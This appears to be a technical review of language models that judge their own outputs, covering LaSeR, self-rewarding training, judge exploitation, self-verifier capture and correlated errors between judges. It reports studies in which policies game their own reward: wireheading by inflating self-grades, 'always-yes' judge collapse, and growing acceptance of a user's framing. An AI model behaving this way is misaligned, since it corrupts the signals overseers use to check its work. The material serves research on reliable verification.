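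Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, treat judging as a second reinforcement learning problem. Given a problem x and a finished solution y, the policy outputs a single token as its verdict, one token for "correct" and another for "incorrect". It earns 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, minus a KL penalty with weight β_v. The objective has the same form as the one for writing responses, so its solution does too. For the "correct" token, z_c, solving for the reward gives

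r(x,y) = β_v log(π(z_c|x,y) / π_ref(z_c|x,y)) + β_v log Z(x,y)

where r is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one.

For whole responses, Z was an intractable sum. Here it covers only one next token, and only the verdict that matches the answer key, z*, earns anything:

Z(x,y) = 1 + π_ref(z*|x,y) · (exp(1/β_v) − 1)

A model that has just finished an answer almost never writes a verdict next. The reference model's log-probability for a special token that ordinary text never uses is about −23, or one chance in 10 billion. At β_v = 0.1, exp(1/β_v) is about 22,000, so Z exceeds 1 by about two millionths and log Z is practically zero. But for common words such as "Yes", Yang and colleagues report only that the probability is below e^−9. At that bound, Z would be 3.7, and ignoring it would shift some scores by 0.13.

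They also found that the reference model's log-probability for the special token hardly varied across 300 problem-solution pairs. They therefore replace it with a constant c, which saves running the reference model:

score = β_v · (log π(z_c|x,y) − c)

Training adds the squared error (score − r)², with a weight of 0.1, to the usual reinforcement learning loss. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct". With c = −23, training pulls the verdict token's log-probability up to −13 (one chance in 440,000) after a right solution and holds it at −23 (one in 10 billion) after a wrong one. Both probabilities are too small to affect the text that the policy writes. When Yang and colleagues tried pushing the token's probability towards 1 instead, the policy became markedly worse at solving problems.

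The derivation is better read as motivation than as proof, because the identity holds only for an optimal verifier and the squared error would train a usable score even without the identity. A token's log-probability is a linear function of the network's last hidden representation, minus a normalizing term, so LaSeR's score resembles an explicit reward model attached to the policy more than an implicit reward. If Razin and colleagues are right about why implicit rewards perform badly on new wording, LaSeR should mostly avoid the problem.

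Yang and colleagues' own objection to the implicit reward is that its size tends to grow with response length, because the log-ratio for a whole response adds up one term per token. They plotted it for 32 solutions to one competition problem, and longer solutions tended to score higher. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so the score can favour errors. One problem is weak evidence, but the concern is plausible. They also cite earlier work in which training the whole-response log-ratio to equal the reward damaged the policy's answers, because doing so ignores β log Z(x), which is not close to zero. LaSeR's score has a fixed scale, so unlike the implicit reward, it can also indicate that none of the candidates is good enough.

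### How accurate the score is

Yang and colleagues compared LaSeR with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They measured how well each model judges solutions with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, or three for the smallest model. The last column shows the F1 score of a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model on the LaSeR policies' solutions.

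| Starting model | Solved, GRPO | Solved, LaSeR | F1, GRPO | F1, LaSeR | F1, 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

The improvement over GRPO shows that training for the task works, but not that a one-token verdict is better than a written critique, because the GRPO models weren't trained to write critiques. The 72B model is a harder comparison. The two 7B policies roughly match it, though they have the advantage of having learned from labels on their own solutions.

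The gains in problem solving are small and depend partly on a further step that mixes the score into the policy's reward. Without that step, the Qwen model solved 41.1% of the problems, slightly less than with GRPO.

The score can still be very useful on hard problems. The Qwen policy answered correctly in 15.4% of its attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition. Its verdicts were 92.2% accurate, with an F1 of 79.6. If nearly every attempt contained a final answer, those figures imply that the policy rejected about 97% of wrong solutions and accepted about 68% of right ones. Roughly 79% of the solutions it accepted would then be right.

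Such scores can also weight a vote. The policy samples several solutions, adds up the scores of those that reach the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. Yang and colleagues report that weighted voting improved on plain majority voting on two benchmarks, but they show the gains only as curves.

### Other ways to produce the verdict

LaSeR's main appeal is that it needs only one extra token per solution. Yang and colleagues contrast it with three earlier methods that they describe as generating solutions and verifications separately, but these methods differ from one another more than that description suggests.

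In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) ask the policy whether a solution is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. The policy has to reread each solution but doesn't have to write a critique. With 512 samples on MATH500, a set of competition problems, their method was 4 points more accurate than a policy without verification training that judged its own solutions. Its verdicts were also about as accurate as those of a separate verifier trained on data from the same run, so sharing weights lost little accuracy. Under GRPO, however, giving verification more weight in training raised the accuracy of verdicts from about 50% to 80% but cut the share of problems solved from about 54% to 35%. A different reinforcement learning algorithm largely avoided this trade-off.

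In Liu and colleagues' method, RISE, the policy writes a critique that ends in a grade. Training adds only one critique for every eight solutions, but at test time each candidate solution needs its own. Models trained with RISE scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher at solving problems than models given the same training without critiques. Weighting a vote among four solutions by their grades added 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

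*RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier that stays separate from the policy. The verifier writes a judgment of each step, and these judgments become part of the policy's reward. With GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%, a much larger gain than any of the single-model methods achieved. The gain came from denser feedback during training, but the method requires training a second network.

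One successor, *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026), has the policy write its solution and its check in one pass. This method took 51% to 71% of RISE's training time and gave more accurate verdicts on average. Early in training, the policy declared every answer correct, which earned more reward as its answers improved. It learned to find errors only once that improvement slowed.

The reward favours leniency. A correct solution earns 1 if the policy accepts it and 0.5 if the policy rejects it, while a wrong solution earns 0 if accepted and 0.25 if rejected. For a solution with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p for accepting and 0.25 + 0.25p for rejecting. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third.

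In *SVR* (2026), the policy states a confidence along with its verdict. Part of its reward depends on the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which discourages overstated confidence. A smaller part is for detecting errors.

Pan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report plain accuracy, which is hard to interpret when most solutions are wrong. The last column shows what a verifier would get by rejecting everything:

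| Model | Solutions right | Verdicts right | Verdicts right if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1.5B | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| RISE, 3B | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| RISE, 7B | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |
| FABSVer, 1.5B | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| FABSVer, 3B | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| FABSVer, 7B | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

On average, the smallest RISE model's verdicts are no more accurate than calling every answer wrong. That baseline would score slightly lower than the table shows, because RISE's grades must also separate wrong answers from missing ones. The average hides some skill on MATH500, where the model solved 54.6% of problems and 75.9% of its verdicts were right. On AIME, where it solved 2.9%, 85.0% of its verdicts were right, but rejecting every answer would have given about 97%. LaSeR's F1 scores are more convincing evidence of skill because no constant verdict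 can produce them.

### Does the score stay accurate when things change?

In all these tests, the policy judged solutions to new problems without an answer key, but its weights were fixed. It is harder to know whether the score would stay accurate if training continued without labels. The policy might begin to write solutions unlike those it had learned to judge, or updates to the shared weights might change how it scores solutions.

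The evidence on the first risk is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained one version of RISE to judge another policy's solutions instead of its own. It solved as many problems as standard RISE, but its verdicts on its own solutions were significantly less accurate. Sareen and colleagues tested the reverse, using their fully trained verifier on solutions from the original, untrained model. Weighted voting still beat majority voting by 5 points. This direction is probably easier, since the verifier must have learned from fairly similar solutions early in its training. In *RL Tango*, a frozen verifier's F1 on a simple word task changed only slightly while the other model trained.

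Learning to predict verdicts can also help a policy judge another model's work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tested policies on solutions by a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. After verification training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy judged 62.3% of the solutions correctly, compared with 46.0% after training only to solve problems. At 7 billion parameters, the advantage was only 0.7 percentage points (69.5% compared with 68.8%).

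Predicting verdicts is harder in new subjects. Sareen and colleagues trained on mathematics and still gained more than 10 points on graduate-level physics questions by weighted voting over 512 samples. This is encouraging, although it measures the accuracy of the final answers rather than of the verdicts. Yang and colleagues retrained LaSeR on general reasoning questions, using labels from a small verifier model. F1 reached only 65 to 70 during training, and mixing the score into the reward made the policy worse. They suspect the policy was weaker in these subjects and the labels were noisy. The score still improved voting.

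One schedule in *Learning to Self-Verify* comes close to testing the second risk. It trains a policy for 400 steps on verification alone, then for 600 steps on solving problems, with no verification labels. But the paper compares schedules by how many problems each policy solved, which doesn't show whether the policy's verdicts stayed accurate. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy like theirs could supply rewards on unlabelled problems, but they leave this to future work. Dash and colleagues found that their model graded itself more and more generously without outside labels, which is a reason to test such rewards before relying on them.

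### Does training bring generation and verification together?

If learning to answer also taught a policy to judge, a score might need few labels to keep up with the policy. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre test this for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated them, with no questions in the training data. They then tested whether each model could produce the right answer, confirm it when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

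The models could verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. It reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the ability to produce the old answers collapsed while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This is mildly encouraging for an internalized score, since it suggests that judgment can survive a good deal of unrelated training.

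Changing a fact caused more trouble. After training on sentences with a new answer, the models produced the new answer instead of the old one but still accepted both. The training data had no sentences stating that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, a coding policy that learns a new version of a library might write only new-style code but still approve code that no longer runs. Its solutions would not reveal the problem.

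These experiments concern recall and use no verifier labels, so they can't show what happens to a score like LaSeR's. For reasoning, the evidence that the two skills improve together is even weaker. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, training small models to solve mathematics problems barely improved their ability to check solutions, although training them to check solutions did help them solve problems.

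### What a test of lasting agreement would need

A direct test would train a policy with verification labels, save a copy, and then continue training without the labels. One branch could train on an unrelated task, a second on solving problems with an answer key, and a third on the policy's own score. The researchers would periodically check each branch against a separate answer key never used in training.

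At every check, the current policy and the saved copy should judge the same fresh solutions. If the saved copy has become less accurate, the solutions now differ from those it learned to judge. If the current policy is less accurate than the saved copy, the updates have damaged its ability to judge. The test should also keep old solutions and include some whose correct answer has changed since labeling stopped.

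The results should report separately the false-positive rate and the share of correct solutions rejected. Suppose a score accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 80% of its problems, 94% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it moves to harder problems and solves 15%, only 41% are correct, even though the score's error rates are the same.

The test also has to be fairly large. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 independent wrong solutions at each check, by the usual standard of 80% power at the 5% level. The 30 problems in a year's AIME are too few, however many times the policy attempts each one, because repeated attempts at a problem tend to share the same mistakes.

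## What happens when the same weights generate and judge

A policy that has learned to judge answers can keep training after the labels run out by using its own verdicts as the reward. It writes responses, scores them and trains on the scores, and each update changes the weights that will produce the next scores. No information about quality enters from outside this loop. Developers may hope that the judge will improve along with the policy.

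### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a frozen reward model cannot learn during training and so limits how good the policy can become. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked responses as people had.

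The fine-tuned model then wrote four responses to each new prompt, graded each one out of 5 three times, and averaged the grades. Training with DPO on the best and worst responses produced the next model, which went through the same steps. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's grading improved too.

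The loop was less closed than the name suggests. The grades stayed fixed during each round of training, only two rounds used self-graded data, and the researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

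*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, which also has the model evaluate its own judgments and trains it to judge better. This addresses the problem of a judge that stops improving, but the extra evaluations add no outside evidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop whose reward is the model's own log-probability for a response. They apply to sharpening and don't show that a model's written verdicts will stay accurate.

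### Three ways for the reward to rise

Suppose a policy answers half of its problems correctly, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.50, and after some training it rises to 0.62. The policy may have improved and now answer 70% of problems correctly. Or it may have exploited the judge, still answering half of the problems correctly but now giving wrong answers that the unchanged judge accepts 44% of the time. Or training may have changed the judge, so that it accepts 92% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, while the policy's answers stayed the same.

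| What changed | Measured reward | Correct answers | Old judge's score for new answers | New judge's score for old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 0.62 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Exploited judge | 0.62 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Rewritten judge | 0.62 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A saved copy of the judge is enough to detect rewriting, but distinguishing better answers from exploitation requires an answer key or other evidence that the judge doesn't already have.

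A policy can exploit any learned judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, warns that a policy can learn to raise its score by inserting self-praising phrases into its predictions. In one experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers to held-out problems that a separate judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, with no detectable gain in the policy's accuracy. Rewriting the judge, by contrast, is possible only if the policy's training can change the judge's weights.

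### Why stopping the gradient does not protect the judge

Let θ stand for the shared weights and r_θ(x,y) for the score they give response y to prompt x. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

E[r_θ(x,y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇ r_θ(x,y)]

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already writes, so it directly rewards lenient judging. Developers can remove the second term by treating each score as a fixed number during the update, which is called a stop-gradient.

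The first term still changes θ, and the judge uses θ. If g is the first term and η is the size of the step, the judge's score for any response y′ changes by approximately

η · g · ∇ r_θ(x,y′)

When the same weights generate and judge, training the generator can also change the score the judge gives to a fixed response. To first order, that score stays the same only if the weight update is perpendicular to the score's gradient, and there is no general reason to expect that. The change could make the judge stricter or more accurate, so it isn't always harmful, but the update isn't chosen to keep the judge accurate.

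A toy model with one shared weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy agrees with a user's claim with probability σ(θ), and the judge accepts agreeing answers with probability σ(θ + 0.5) and disagreeing answers with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0, the policy agrees half the time and the average reward is 0.56. Because agreeing answers score slightly higher, training raises θ. At θ = 2, the policy agrees 88% of the time and the average reward is 0.92. If the judge had been frozen at θ = 0, the same policy change would have raised the reward only to 0.61. Most of the increase therefore comes from the judge becoming more lenient, even though no gradient passed through it.

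If leniency raised every score equally, it would do little harm under an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. The comparison becomes less useful if leniency changes how the judge ranks the responses or gives nearly all of them the top score.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a related effect in small networks trained without outside labels, where an update for one task also changes the outputs for others. Networks that would otherwise have been stable collapsed more often as the researchers strengthened this coupling. Nearly every run collapsed once an update affected other tasks about as strongly as its own. Some networks ended up confident but no more accurate than chance. These were toy networks with no separate judging task, so the results support the general mechanism more than any prediction about language models.

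### When training rewards the grade directly

Some forms of self-grading do nothing to stop a model from raising its reward by inflating its own grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had a model answer a question and then write a grade for its answer between 0 and 1. Training reinforced the tokens of the grade as well as those of the answer. If the grade is the reward, always writing 1 earns the maximum, whatever the answer. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains.

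When its own grades were the reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned within 500 rounds of training to give high grades to one-sentence news summaries with low ROUGE scores. Its reward reached about 0.95, but its ROUGE score was about 0.05. When ROUGE was the reward, the model scored about 0.20. In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but only ROUGE affected the reward. Its grades were then about 0.55 higher than its ROUGE scores, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

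A good summary may share few words with the reference, so the 0.55 is not necessarily overconfidence. The difference between 0.55 and 0.92 is better evidence, because both conditions used the same prompts and differed only in the source of the reward. Grade inflation was only about 0.20 when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Inflation didn't always prevent learning. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic but still got 75% of the problems right.

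### Frozen and shared judges in an image generator

When the gradient never passes through the judge, the effects of sharing weights are harder to identify, because the same training run may teach the policy to exploit the judge and also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) separated these two effects in Scale-RAE, an image generator with about 3.9 billion parameters. The model first produces a latent, a set of numbers that a decoder can turn into pixels. Its language model can judge from the latent whether the image matches the prompt, without decoding it. The score depends on how strongly the language model favours "Yes" as its next token.

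Chen and Pan left the original weights unchanged and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters. The shared judge used the original weights plus the adapters as they changed, while the frozen judge used only the original weights. In both cases they trained the same adapters for the policy, with a stop-gradient on the reward, so the two conditions differed only in the weights the judge used.

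They ran the same comparison with a denoising judge, which adds noise to a latent and measures how well the model can predict the clean version. Unlike the first judge, which they call semantic, it doesn't assess whether the image matches the prompt. They trained five models for 2,000 steps for each of the four combinations. The table shows the change in score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts. The untrained model scored 49.5 out of 100. The table also shows how varied the images for each prompt were, on a scale where the untrained model is 1.

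| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With the semantic judges, the policy's self-assigned reward rose while the average score from three outside models of human preference fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. The frozen judge was enough to cause most of the damage on GenEval. Since its weights never changed, that damage must have come from the policy exploiting the judge.

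The resulting images looked normal but departed from their prompts. In one example, a white truck became a van. Human raters compared images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they judged the untrained model's image the better match to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge policy and 74% with the shared-judge policy. They had no clear preference about how well the images were rendered.

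The images' likelihoods were also still within the original model's normal range, so the policy could exploit the judge without producing strange images. This probably explains why a penalty for moving away from the original model worked poorly. Chen and Pan tried seven settings with the shared judge, from no penalty to a strong one. None allowed a substantial rise in self-reward without a clear fall in the outside scores.

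The denoising judge is a weaker control than it appears in the table, because its reward rose by only about 0.2, compared with 3.8 for the shared semantic judge. The result shows that this kind of training doesn't always reduce GenEval scores, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a policy raised a denoising reward substantially.

### How much damage comes from rewriting

The extra 1.8-point loss on GenEval with the shared judge is by itself weak evidence of rewriting, because standard errors for trained models in this study are often about one point. Chen and Pan also ran a more direct test. Before training, they fixed a set of 300 prompts, each with one latent that matched it and one that didn't. They then measured how reliably each judge scored matching latents above mismatched ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither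 its weights nor the test changed. The shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance, falling to a median of 0.630, with all five runs ending between 0.61 and 0.67.

The training had made the judge worse at distinguishing good images from bad ones. Leniency alone would not explain the drop, because raising every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The judge was weakest on near misses, where the mismatched latent partly fitted the prompt.

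In a separate set of runs, Chen and Pan varied how closely the judge followed the policy's changing weights. The outside scores below are standardized averages from the three preference models.

| Weights used by the judge | Fall in ranking score | Change in outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of past weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Copy saved at step 250 | 0.06 | −0.54 |
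| Original weights | 0 | −0.58 |

The less the judge's weights could change, the less its ranking deteriorated. But freezing the judge prevented only about half of the drop in outside scores. The rest came from exploitation, which Chen and Pan address later in the study by adding a small number of outside scores.

Sharing weights can also be harmful when the policy supplies only the judge's inputs. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned correction to a reward, computed from numerical representations of the prompt and response. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, was 90.8% when these representations came from a frozen model and 87.1% when they came from the policy as it changed during training.

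### A frozen judge becomes outdated

Freezing the judge keeps training from changing it, but its skills then stay fixed while the policy produces new kinds of responses. Chen and Pan found that the correlation between the frozen semantic judge's ranking of current images and the outside models' ranking fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This figure probably overstates how fast a judge becomes outdated from a change in the images alone, because the policy was training on that same judge and was being pushed towards its mistakes. The correlation could also fall if most images came to receive similarly high scores, even if the judge hadn't become less accurate on any particular image. A cleaner test would train the policy on another reward and check the frozen judge during training.

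Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only temporarily. Chen and Pan trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on current images it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Agreement with the outside models recovered to a median peak of 0.50 after the first update but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round. The labels let the judge train on new images but added no independent information about which ones were good.

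Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found steady gains, and their model also judged better after training on its own grades. The results may differ partly because Yuan's group ran only two self-graded rounds. They also had outside help in choosing checkpoints and started from a model whose grading examples agreed with human rankings.

Outdated feedback is a problem for language agents too. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent because the agent's mistakes change as it learns. Freezing the critic lowered final performance in all four environments tested. In an online shopping task, the version with the frozen critic did well early on but fell behind as the agent's remaining mistakes became subtler. A developer who freezes a judge therefore needs a way to tell when it is outdated, while continuing to train the judge requires labels from another source.

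### Safeguards for a language model that grades itself

Dash and colleagues ran into the problem with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They divided each instruction into a checklist, with items such as using exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. The policy checked its own responses against each item, and its reward depended on how many items it marked as passed. Without safeguards, its accuracy on IFEval fell sharply, as the first section described. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the judge comes to approve almost everything.

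Besides the incentive for leniency, another proposed cause is the biases that the policy and judge share. The judge may be most overconfident about the responses that the policy finds easiest to write. The incentive for leniency applies fully if training reinforces the verdicts themselves. If training reinforces only the responses, leniency has to arise as a side effect, as in the toy model above.

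A judge that approves everything gives the policy nothing to learn from. That would stop progress, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 19 points. Either the remaining differences in reward must have favoured worse responses, or the updates must have damaged the policy in some other way. GRPO may have contributed because it usually rescales rewards within each group of responses, so if seven out of eight responses pass and one fails by mistake, that mistake has a large effect on the update.

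Dash and colleagues used four safeguards. First, they trained the judge on examples whose correct verdicts they already knew. Second, they took several votes on each checklist item to reduce noise. Third, they trained the judge on the policy's recent responses, but only on items where the votes were fairly one-sided. With eight votes, an item passed if it got at least six "yes" votes and failed if it got at most three, and they discarded items with four or five. Fourth, if a response failed any item, they penalized every "yes" vote on that response, even votes on items it might have passed.

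The penalty has a basis in the formula for the target distribution. Raising a response's reward makes that response more likely only relative to other responses, because the normalizer Z(x) rises too. Differentiating log Z(x) gives a term that lowers the scores of the policy's own samples. Dash and colleagues approximated this term but applied it only to selected failures, to avoid teaching the judge to reject good responses.

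With three votes, labelled examples and a strong penalty, accuracy after 100 steps was 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and eight votes raised it to 77.0%. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of less than a point could easily be noise. The recovery from collapse is much larger, though the runs stopped at different points:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
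|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Current policy, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Current policy, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |

The two GPT-OSS models are external verifiers from OpenAI, and both are much larger than the judge used by the safeguarded policy. The table can't show how much of that policy's disadvantage comes from judging itself, because its judge was smaller and because it might have kept improving or collapsed after step 100. The safeguards also depended on labelled examples, so the most successful version of self-judging still relied on outside information.

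The copy of the starting policy is the closest thing here to a frozen version of the same judge. Training on its verdicts produced no improvement and no measurable harm. This suggests that the changing weights were a major cause of the collapse, although the run with the copy was half as long as the one that collapsed. The result also differs from Chen and Pan's, in which a frozen judge alone did serious damage. How easily a policy can exploit its frozen starting judge probably depends on the task and on how hard training optimizes against that judge.

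A judge the same size as the policy can also be useful. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that served as its own judge did nearly as well on four open-ended benchmarks as when larger models judged it, including one with 30 billion parameters. That comparison tests how capable a judge needs to be. Testing whether changing the judge's weights does harm would also require comparing frozen and changing versions of the same judge.

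### Judging arguments in pairs

A judge that compares two responses can't make both win, so pairwise judging removes most of the incentive for leniency. The policy can still exploit the judge's preferences, and training can still change those preferences. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this kind of self-judging loop on moral arguments, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

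In one experiment, a policy argued each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments per prompt and then compared all 28 pairs, using weights that changed at every training step. The policy saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the policy's preference changed with the order. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve its moral judgments.

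The policy became more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It also hedged its advice less, and its arguments used more words such as "must" and "should", which the reward favoured. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted a user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. The policy itself judged these cases, but a larger frozen model also found an increase.

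The researchers tested the judge separately on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. On pairs where it gave a clear preference both before and after training, its agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But it failed to give a clear preference on 47.3% of all pairs, up from 33.5%, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the arguments. Training therefore made the policy less consistent when judging arguments, even though it became more consistent when answering moral questions, so a developer who tested only the answers would have missed the decline.

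The study cannot show that sharing weights caused these changes, because none of the runs used a fixed judge. A fixed judge with the same taste for confident verdicts might have affected the policy in much the same way. Showing the untrained model four examples of decisive answers made it even more consistent and raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Decisiveness may therefore make a model more likely to accept a user's premises, however the model becomes decisive. The experiment used one small model and ran each configuration once, although two training variants produced broadly the same pattern.

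### When the target moves towards the policy

The amortization gap compares a policy with a target that depends on the reward, so changing the judge changes the target. The next table uses the earlier three-response example at β = 1, where the untrained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It shows what happens when the judge changes but the policy stays the same.

| Judge's scores for A, B and C | Average reward | Divergence from the target (nats) |
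|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

Raising every score by one increases the reward but does not change the target. Raising only the score of A, the worst response but the one the policy writes most often, moves the target towards the policy. When the judge gives every response the same score, the target is the reference policy, so an untrained policy appears to match it perfectly. More generally, the measured gap between policy and target is zero whenever the judge's scores equal the policy's implicit reward plus a constant, however poor the policy is.

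This is analogous to the way a variational autoencoder's generative model can adapt to its encoder. In both cases, a small gap may mean that the target has moved towards the approximation. None of these experiments measured the amortization gap of a policy that judges itself, so this is only an analogy. Unlike a closed loop, the autoencoder is also trained to assign high probability to real images, which penalizes adapting to the encoder if that makes the generative model fit the data worse. The labelled examples that Dash and colleagues used similarly penalize the judge for verdicts that no longer match known answers.

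## When a second judge counts as an independent check

Keeping a judge's weights out of the policy's training prevents that training from changing the judge, but the judge can still miss the policy's mistakes. Even two models from different companies can accept the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the answer is right.

Two judges are independent on wrong answers if each is no more likely to accept a wrong answer when the other has accepted it, whatever else they have in common.

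### What correlated errors cost

For two judges with false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong answers that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose each judge misses 10% of wrong answers:

| Correlation of errors | Both judges accept | Second judge accepts what the first has accepted |
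|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most once a policy has trained against one of the judges, because that judge will accept most of the policy's remaining errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the other judge would also accept 37% of the errors that the first one accepts, and probably more if training has produced unusually convincing errors.

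A low correlation doesn't always make up for poor accuracy. Pairing the first judge with one that misses 5% of wrong answers leaves 2.5% undetected at a correlation of 0.3. A partner that misses 20% leaves 3.2% undetected, even at a correlation of 0.1.

Judges' errors can also correlate because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers are so obvious that no judge accepts them, and each judge independently accepts 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 10% of all wrong answers, but both accept the same wrong answer 2% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation depends on the answers as well as the judges, so a figure measured on one set of answers may not hold for another.

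### Where independence can come from

A second judge may have different weights, and so different habits and gaps in knowledge. Its verdicts may play no part in training or selecting the policy, which gives the policy no chance to adapt to them directly. Or it may have different evidence, such as the result of running a program that other judges only read. A check can have any combination of these properties:

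| Check on a coding policy | Different weights | Excluded from training | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model, used as the reward | Yes | No | No |
| The same model, used only for audits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software tests, used as the reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Held-out software tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evidence about the task itself is usually harder to get. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robot policies and found that the quicker and easier a verdict was to get, the less a high score revealed about the task. Scores computed from the policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty, were the easiest to get, but they measure the policy and are only indirect evidence about the task.

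### Different models, similar mistakes

Two judges with different weights can still make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims as true or false, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose a judge by its family.

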